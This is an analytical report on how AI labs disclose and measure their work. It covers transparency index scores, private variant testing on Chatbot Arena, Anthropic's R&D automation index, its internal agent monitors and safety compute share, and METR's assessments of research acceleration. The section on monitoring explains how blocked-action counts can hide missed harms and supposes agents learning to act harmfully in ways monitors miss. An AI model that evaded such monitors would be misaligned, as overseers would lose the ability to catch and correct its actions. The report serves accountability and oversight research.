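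The list of companies also changed, as four of the 13 in 2025 were new (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI). The published scores and group averages imply that these four averaged about 22 points, compared with about 49 for the nine returning companies. Without the newcomers, the fall would have been roughly half as large.

Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, which could easily be due to the new questions. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, and these falls are harder to explain that way. However, Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves that year.

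Facts that do not depend on the questions are better evidence of a retreat. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but did not do so for its 2025 model.

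Companies published least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the economic effects. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for the resources behind their models, and Midjourney and Mistral scored none. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported. This makes all of their benchmark scores less reliable, because a model can do well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones.

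The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If customers assumed the worst about every unanswered question, as the unravelling argument requires, a company in the middle would gain by answering more of them. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do.

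### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

System cards usually contain benchmark scores that the lab calculated itself. Chatbot Arena looks more independent, because members of the public do the judging. A visitor to the website types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from their wins and losses. On the site's scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

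P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are their scores. Two models with the same score should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena's operators let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

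This is the best-of-many problem, but some of the 100-point gain may be real. By the earlier calculation, gaining that much from ten tries implies a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants' scores, assuming a normal distribution. If that spread reflects differences in quality, the company has found a better model and its score is roughly right, but if the spread is due to chance, the score is too high. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and found that a company could gain even when its models were identical, so at least part of the advantage is luck.

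LMArena, the organisation behind the site, rejected the criticism, replying that any company could submit more models and that one company's choice to run more tests did not make the treatment of another unfair. It also saw no sense in listing scores for models that the public could not use. The option to submit more models answers the complaint that the rules favoured some companies, if all of them knew about it. But a reader who sees one score still cannot tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of 27. LMArena could fix this by printing the number of variants tested next to the score, without naming any unreleased model.

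Outsiders caught another problem with Llama 4 more quickly. Meta had reached second place with an unreleased version tuned for conversation, and the released model ranked far lower once people could vote on it. Outsiders could compare the two because Meta let anyone download the released model, which most frontier labs do not allow.

### What outsiders could do with the reports

Model reports have been most useful to outsiders for detecting problems. A missing report is easy to notice, and a thin one can prompt more specific questions. After Google mentioned unnamed testers in April, journalists and parliamentarians pursued the matter and learned that British government testers had received the model only after the public did. The answer took four months, and Google faced no penalty for the delay.

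Outsiders can sometimes compare models from the same lab, as they did with GPT-4.1 and o3, but comparing models from different labs is much harder. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and the prompts. They found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. When two labs report different scores on the same benchmark, the difference may come from the models or from how each lab ran the test.

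Even comparing how promptly developers report on their models requires outside records. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro as 27 June 2025, which is when Google last updated the card. A reader cannot tell from that date that Google published the first version on 16 April, three weeks after releasing the model.

A lab can also drop a subject from its reports. In the week it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it assesses before a release under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Kahn and Nolan reported that some experts praised OpenAI for explaining its process clearly, while others found the changes alarming. Both groups could read the new policy because OpenAI had published it, but neither could make the company keep testing for persuasion. Some governments have since required model reports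 by law.

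## Anthropic's figures on how much research its AI does

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures about its own work, whereas system cards describe models. The figures cover how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, how closely the company oversees its AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks), and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic called the numbers a snapshot and said it would expect them to shift if labs coordinated to slow down.

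### Rating the work

Anthropic describes its first measure, the R&D Automation Index, as a prototype. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. According to Mint, AI at AL3 "collaborates": it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would have to identify a problem, decide what work was needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

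To apply the scale, Anthropic went through records of its work, including Slack messages and other internal documents, and had Claude rate the tasks. Claude rated 26% of the August work at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or AL4, and none at AL5. In February, less than 1% of the work had been at AL4.

By subtraction, at least 64% of the August work was at AL3, so the headline figure depends heavily on how the rater distinguishes AL3 from AL4. Suppose a researcher asks Claude why a training run became unstable. Claude suggests three causes, the researcher picks one, and Claude writes and tests the fix. One rater might choose AL4 because Claude did most of the work, while another might choose AL3 because the researcher made the key decision.

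Even careless mistakes with no bias behind them would push the figure up, because there is more AL3 work to misplace. Suppose that 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4 and that the rater puts one task in ten on the wrong side of the line, in both directions. If a is the true share at AL4, the measured share is

0.9a + 0.1(0.9 − a) = 0.26

which gives a true share of about 21%. The February figure is some reassurance here. A rater that routinely promoted collaborative work to AL4 would have found more than 1% of it in February, unless little of the work was collaborative then. But borderline cases probably became more common as Claude improved, so the error rate could have grown too.

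Business Today reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The records may add to this risk, because an agent typically leaves a full log of what it did, whereas a researcher may solve a problem on a walk and write two lines about it. A rater who sees only the records could easily give the agent too much credit. As a check, the employees who did the work could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often their ratings matched Claude's.

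The line between AL4 and AL5 depends on human supervision, which is getting harder to provide. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in October, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Supervisors who can't read all the output must choose what to check. If they check very little, work classified as AL4 can be close to AL5 in practice, so the "none fully autonomous" figure is less reassuring than it seems.

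### What 26% of the work could mean

A share of "work" can be a share of tasks, of hours, or of something harder to count such as importance. The choice can change the result completely. Imagine 100 research tasks, of which Claude leads 26 and people lead 74. If Claude's tasks would each take a person one hour and the others would each take five, then Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only

26 / (26 + 74 × 5) = 26/396 ≈ 6.6%

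of the hours. If the lengths were the other way round, Claude would lead about 64% of the hours. A reader who doesn't know the weights cannot tell these situations apart, although one describes a company that has handed over its small chores and the other a company that has handed over most of its research.

Weighting by hours would still not show how much faster the research goes. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI takes over a share f of the hours and does that work instantly, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast for 26% of hours and 1.07 times for 6.6%. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.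 *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report, cited the same law. Human review of code had already become the bottleneck at the company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

A further difficulty is that having AI changes what work a company does. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised this point in calling the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure. Suppose people at a lab do 100 tasks a week and AI does none. The lab then gets agents to run 35 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now does 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people still do everything they did previously. The percentage is the same whether the extra experiments are valuable or worthless.

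Anthropic's other figures show how much the result can depend on the unit of measurement. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents, which individual employees direct, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. By that measure, AI did about 86% of the combined hours. For the same month, the index put the share of research led by Claude at 26%. The two figures also cover different staff, since the employment study included sales and legal work.

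But the study found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If the six-to-one ratio includes the waiting, agents were active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour, and their share of the combined hours falls from 86% to 55%. People also spend more of their time setting up, directing and supervising AI. This "meta-work" rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

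Counting code has similar problems. The Decoder reported that in June Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, and more than 90% if scripts and experimental code were counted. In November, Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported, citing the company's filing for its stock market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. This is a clear increase if "contributions" covers only production code, but there may have been no increase if it also covers scripts and experimental code.

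The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to productivity. A post on Redwood Research's blog argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably become much less than ten times as productive. The post's guess was less than twice, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's later figures fit this argument fairly well. Rai reports that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, while METR, which examined the company from inside, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The periods differ, and models can improve for reasons other than better code, but a gap that wide makes it hard to treat code volume as a measure of progress.

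Wilmers and colleagues have better evidence that the tools help. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as those employees adopted new AI tools. This rules out the explanation that the most productive people use AI more. Other changes at the company in the same months may still explain part of the increase, and the study measured outputs such as contracts processed and sales closed, which are easier to count than research progress.

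### What the monitor blocked

The second measure concerns oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Every action they take passes through an online monitor before it goes ahead, usually within seconds. A separate offline system later examines the records for problems that develop slowly or across several agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic measures the monitors' coverage (the share of actions they examine), their latency (how long they take), and the rate at which they escalate cases.

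All three figures describe how the monitors operate, and a useless monitor could do well on them. One that approved every action immediately would have full coverage, very low latency and no escalations.

The blocked decisions, about 21,000 in a billion or one in 47,000, include both harmful actions that the online monitor caught and harmless ones that it stopped by mistake. The figure excludes harmful actions that the monitor let through. Very different situations would produce the same published number, as these invented cases show.

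| Harmful decisions among a billion | Harmful decisions blocked | Harmless decisions blocked | Total blocked | Harmful decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 20,500 | 21,000 | 500 |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 2,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 180,000 |

In the first case, the monitor mostly interrupts harmless work. In the second it works well, and in the third it misses nine out of ten harmful actions. A change in the figure over time would be just as ambiguous. If the monitor blocked only one decision in 100,000 next year, the agents might be behaving better, the monitor might have become worse, or the agents might have learned to do harmful things in ways it does not detect.

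People cannot find the missed cases just by reading a sample of what the monitor allowed. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen decisions and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At that limit, a billion decisions would still include 300,000 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read about 141,000 decisions and find nothing harmful to lower the limit to one in 47,000, the rate at which the monitor blocks.

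Deliberate tests take less work. A lab can plant 1,000 actions it knows are harmful and count how many the monitor stops. If it stops 900, its detection rate on that kind of action is about 90%, give or take two percentage points. But planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the same team designs the monitor and the test. An outside assessor could write the cases instead.

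The offline system passes very little of this activity to a person. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, for further automated review. Humans receive about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. These figures imply that the system reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one to two million. That may be enough, since most of the transcripts are presumably routine, but the safety of the arrangement depends almost entirely on how well the automated stages sort the cases.

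The two systems' rates may also have different denominators. A billion decisions a month is about 230 million a week, or only two to five decisions per transcript. That seems low for agents that do research and engineering, so the offline system may cover more activity than the billion decisions that the online monitor examined. An overseer who wanted to combine the two rates would first need to know whether they cover the same activity.

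According to Infobae, Anthropic said that individual agents rarely misbehave but cautioned that a single decision could have greater consequences as automation increases. The same low rate of misbehavior would then be less reassuring than it is now.

### One week of computing power

The third measure is the share of research computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic reports about 6% overall and 12% within AI-driven research, both for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

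AI research varies a lot from week to week, so one week is a short sample. Suppose safety work normally uses 6 units of computing power a week and everything else uses 94. If a large training experiment doubles the other work to 188 units, the safety share drops from 6% to 3.1%, and if the other work halves, the share rises to 11.3%, even though the amount of safety work is the same. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but a lab with 52 weeks to choose from could easily find one. Publishing figures for every week, or a yearly total, would remove the doubt.

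The share also depends on what counts as safety. Infobae gives as examples alignment, evaluation and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. All three are hard to separate from ordinary development. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully is alignment work, but it also makes a product that customers prefer. Testing whether a model can break into computer systems shows developers both how dangerous and how capable it is. Two labs with identical research programmes could report quite different shares if one counted these activities as safety and the other as ordinary development.

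Anthropic called its estimates conservative, which suggests that the true share is higher. It also pointed out that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. A team of ten people who study a model's reasoning with pen and paper would add almost nothing to the measured total.

AI-driven safety work is part of all safety work, so it cannot use more than 6% of the total computing power. If it makes up 12% of AI-driven research, then AI-driven research cannot use more than half of the total. If AI-driven research used a quarter, safety would account for only 4% of the remaining computing power. Claude-driven research therefore seems to lean more towards safety than the company's other research. This may be because some safety work is easy to automate. Rai reports that Anthropic uses Claude to automate evaluations and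 safety audits, as well as to run experiments and process training data.

One of the main uncertainties about automating AI research is whether safety research will keep pace with capabilities, and this is the only one of the three measures that addresses the balance between them. But it measures spending rather than results, so a lab could double the share and learn nothing useful. A lab could also keep the share at 6% while the amount doubled because its budget grew. The figure would be most informative for tracking one lab over several years under a fixed definition, which is possible only if Anthropic keeps publishing it.

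### What OpenAI and Google published

In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often its AI completed real research tasks of different lengths within the company. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and in November OpenAI published an update with a revised method and a longer series. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do.

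Naam compared them with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. On METR's test tasks, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at an 80% success rate in early 2026. On real work at the same success rate, Naam puts the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates for current models, extrapolated from METR's tests and a general capability index, are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times Naam's figures. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predicted.

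He attributes the gap to test designers needing tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which are rare in real research. This is persuasive, but some of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google measured their tasks by the time their own experts would take, that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold and a 41-fold gap to about fourfold.

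OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks in its data to give the AI. They may hand over harder problems as the models improve, so that the success rate barely changes. They may also avoid tasks they expect the AI to fail, which would inflate the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by running each new model on a fixed sample of old tasks.

Of all these figures, the two horizons come closest to being comparable, but they still do not support a ranking. Naam raised OpenAI's number above the one the company reported to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the AI's tools. He gives no such adjustment for Google's nine minutes. Part of the seven-minute difference therefore comes from his correction, and the rest could come from differences in the tasks each company included.

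Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also said that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. The gap between this figure and Anthropic's 90% is weak evidence that Anthropic is further ahead in automating research, because Google's figure also covers code for products such as its search engine, maps and email service. The two figures may also rest on different definitions, since a company can count code as AI-generated when a person accepted a suggested line, or only when an agent wrote the whole change.

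| Figure | What it counts | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of AI R&D | Work found in internal records, August 2026 | Claude rated it, and the result depends on the weights |
| Anthropic: Claude writes over 90% of code contributions | Contributions to the codebase, September 2026 | Includes code of little value |
| Google: AI generates 50% of new code | New code throughout the company, 2026 | Covers products unrelated to AI research |
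| OpenAI: 16-minute tasks at 80% success | Tasks done with AI inside the company, 2026 | Naam adjusted the reported figure |
| Google: nine-minute tasks at 80% success | Tasks done with AI inside the company, one period | No matching adjustment or series over time |

The rows of this table can't be converted into one another. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 16 minutes can both be accurate even if the two companies are equally advanced. One possible explanation is repeated attempts. An AI that succeeds on half of its attempts will succeed at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time, if the attempts are independent, and a supervisor who keeps the best attempt may fairly say that the AI led the work. Another is that Claude leads many short tasks and few long ones. The data from OpenAI and Google make this second explanation more likely, since AI at both companies was reliable only on short tasks.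 That possibility is a good reason to ask Anthropic for its index in hours.

Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he wants labs to compete over how much they publish. Google followed OpenAI's format within weeks, which is some evidence that this can happen. CSET found existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and made the broader proposal of collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. The commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders write the staff survey they would like labs to run, because companies may not know what to ask. All three proposals would still rely on the labs to supply the data. CSET's would at least let someone else choose the indicators, which is what comparison between companies most needs.

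### Why the likely bias has no single direction

Anthropic has a reason to report a high figure because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Rai, the company told investors in its filing that its internal use of Claude keeps "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthens its lead. It also reported in the filing that, from April 2026, the value of this internal use at customer prices exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay. An investor who believes that Claude builds better versions of itself will pay more for the company, and a customer who believes this may pay more for Claude.

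A high figure also supports Anthropic's political position. Its chief executive had called for an AI slowdown, and his argument becomes more urgent the more research AI does. Days after that call, the company presented its measurements as information for a world considering whether to slow AI development.

But Anthropic's safety policy gives it a reason to report a low figure. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more powerful, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. thezvi quotes Cotra as saying, after she read her METR colleagues' findings, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. The threshold concerns the speed of progress, so no value of the automation index would cross it automatically. Still, if Anthropic reported that AI led most of its research, it would find it harder to argue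 that AI had not dramatically accelerated that research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded by promising a report on where the company stands against the policy.

The same company can therefore gain from reporting a high number in one document and a low number in another, without falsifying either. It can tell investors that AI writes more than 90% of its code and describe its overall acceleration more cautiously in its risk reports. It also faces much less legal risk for a misleading blog post about safety than for a misleading securities filing, which can lead to penalties.

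Anthropic has incentives to report both a high figure and a low one, so a regulator cannot safely treat 26% as either a ceiling or a floor. If the company were known to want the highest possible figure, the regulator could treat 26% as a ceiling and plan for something lower, or as a floor if the company clearly wanted a low figure.

Anthropic probably faces little pressure to keep the index low now, because it has not tied any obligation to a particular value. That would change if a legislature required, for example, extra safeguards once AI led half of a lab's research. The lab would then gain by rating borderline tasks AL3, and whether the law applied would depend on the ambiguous line between "collaborates" and "leads".

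## METR's check of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's automation index measures how much of the research Claude does, not how much faster the research goes. METR examined speed twice in 2026. In May, it reviewed an argument Anthropic had published in February and accepted the conclusion but not the evidence. In November, it reported on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and found more acceleration than Anthropic had publicly disclosed.

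### The February argument and the staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other sciences because it understands that field best. It then argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level (L4) researcher at the company.

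Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models and could no longer settle that point. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have had to choose that answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

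Five of the 16 participants initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

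Anthropic sent these follow-up messages only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but nobody asked them to reconsider. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the exchanges, but found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

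The wording may have pushed answers the same way. Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling a stricter safety level in or out. In the table with the crucial question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the coarse answer options a significant problem, and the framing and small sample minor ones. It also doubted that employees could judge such things well, given its own earlier trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.

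METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Unpublished evidence from Anthropic, including results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, made the risk look lower. METR still needed evidence from outside the company, so it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the risk report.

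A model that a lab has not released has no such record of public use, so an assessor would depend much more on the lab's own tests and surveys, which were the weak part of the February argument.

METR objected that research could speed up greatly before it is fully automated. For example, AI could take over engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the direction of research. METR recommended that Anthropic track measures that might show such a speedup earlier, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on each input to research. For future surveys, it suggested neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

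METR prepared a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

### What a fourfold productivity gain would mean

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public at the time, Anthropic reported that staff estimated their productivity gain at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several possible meanings of this figure and argues that outsiders could not tell which one Anthropic intended or how far the company believed it.

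The strongest interpretation of Anthropic's claim is that AI helps as much as if every employee worked at four times the normal speed, in meetings as well as in coding. A weaker one is that AI helps as much as quadrupling the number of employees, who would have to divide the work and coordinate. The claim could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is weaker still if staff chose some of those tasks only because AI made them easy.

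Redwood Research used a simple model to estimate what the strongest meaning would imply. Suppose employees work s times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same. The speed of research then rises to about s^0.55, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research also assumes that research produces about two-thirds of AI progress, while larger training runs produce the rest. The overall speed of progress is therefore

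(2/3) × s^0.55 + 1/3

For s = 4, this gives progress at about 1.75 times the normal speed. Redwood Research thought a true gain of 4 very unlikely. Its own guess was about 1.55, which by the same formula gives progress at 1.2 times the normal speed. If it came to believe the higher figure, it would cut its median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding from four years to about 1.3.

Anthropic had argued that doubling the overall speed of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Under Redwood Research's formula, a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the formula's exponent, which is a guess. Redwood Research also considered exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values a fourfold gain makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. A better survey would settle only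 part of the disagreement, since the two sides also differ on how much research speeds up when employees work faster.

Anthropic also argued in the system card that even if AI had helped to make Mythos Preview unusually capable, the help came from earlier models, so it did not implicate the new one. Redwood Research replied in the post that the opposite follows, because if weaker models can speed up research a lot, a stronger model should speed it up more.

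Averages can also hide how much employees disagree. A forum post by Wunan relays an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of two times and a mean of more than three, so some must have given much higher answers than the rest. METR (2026) tried to be more precise in its own survey by asking separately about the speed of work and the value of what people produced, since writing twice as many reports doesn't necessarily produce twice the value. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the 349 technical workers who replied reported a median gain in value of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that.

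### Eleven weeks with internal data

The November assessment relied much less on what employees believed. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal analyses of open questions. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and met often with two researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration at the company.

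Some limits remained. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics. METR described its supply of information as "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI. Such an index combines many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two took different tests. Epoch AI's original index assigns a capability C to each model and a difficulty D to each benchmark, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores:

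expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When a benchmark becomes too easy to separate the newest models, harder ones can replace it on the same scale.

METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the AECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the faster growth. But the interval does not account for the possibility that points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down, or that the index leaves out important abilities.

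After also considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, though the team still disagreed about parts of it.

The finding contradicted METR's expectations. A large acceleration had seemed unlikely because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, and because progress depends partly on computing power. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's expectations are therefore unlikely to have led it to read a doubling into ambiguous data.

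Anthropic, not METR, built the index, ran the models and supplied the scores. METR could inspect sample tasks and answers, which is a better check than outsiders usually get, but an error in Anthropic's scoring could still have affected both Anthropic's estimate and METR's.

### Released and unreleased models

METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's latest published figure mainly because it included unreleased models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the newer models raised this to 1.9. The Indian Express gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

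The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the margin of error. The extra models matter more because they are evidence against the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 had partly supported that view. It estimated the earlier trend at about 13.6 index points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend, but the later, weaker Opus 4.7 only one point above it.

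A single jump and a lasting acceleration can look the same for months. Suppose an index used to rise by 14 points a year. The table shows its total gain if it continues at that rate, if it jumps six points at the start and then returns to that rate, and if it rises 1.9 times as fast throughout.

| | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 7 | 14 |
| Jump of 6 points, then old rate | 13 | 20 |
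| 1.9 times the old rate | 13.3 | 26.6 |

After six months, nobody could tell the second case from the third. After a year they are almost seven points apart, but an outsider would notice only if the lab had released its latest models. An overseer who waits for public releases may therefore learn several months later than the lab that progress has accelerated.

When researchers include unreleased models, they have to date every model in the same way. If a lab usually releases a model three months after finishing it, dating the old models by release and the new ones by completion would make 15 months of progress appear to take 12. Progress would seem 1.25 times as fast even if its pace hadn't changed.

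### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, Infobae reports, though METR stressed how uncertain this was. The 80% applies only to the increase in speed. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI added about 0.8 times the old rate, so without its help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

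METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic had begun to expand its training runs more quickly. Other explanations, such as better ideas from Anthropic's researchers, are harder to rule out. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since then.

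The interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling caused by AI but were hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express describes this figure as the average, but Infobae gives it as the maximum. The figure was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

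Under Redwood Research's formula, a true 12-fold gain in working speed would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, and a 5.3-fold gain would be enough to double the pace of progress. The two comparisons differ slightly because the poll asked employees to imagine having no AI, while METR used a period when they already had some. Even so, the poll answers look too high if they refer to working speed.

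People still directed the research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic had described "signs of life". METR had warned in May about this situation, in which AI speeds up research considerably without taking it over. METR also found no shortage of computing power, data or ideas likely to stop further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, and its view of these possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

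METR listed reasons why its overall estimate could be wrong in either direction. It might be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice. It might be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate were a quarter higher than the one METR used, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

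The emphasis on easily checked tasks is probably the most serious of these problems, because success rates are much lower on real research at OpenAI and Google than on METR's test tasks. Better tests may not arrive soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published two weeks after the assessment, used evidence from public models and concluded that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

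### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, two days after METR began work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, says the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident in that rating, partly because its best tests had become too easy. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

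METR read both the public report and a private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL.

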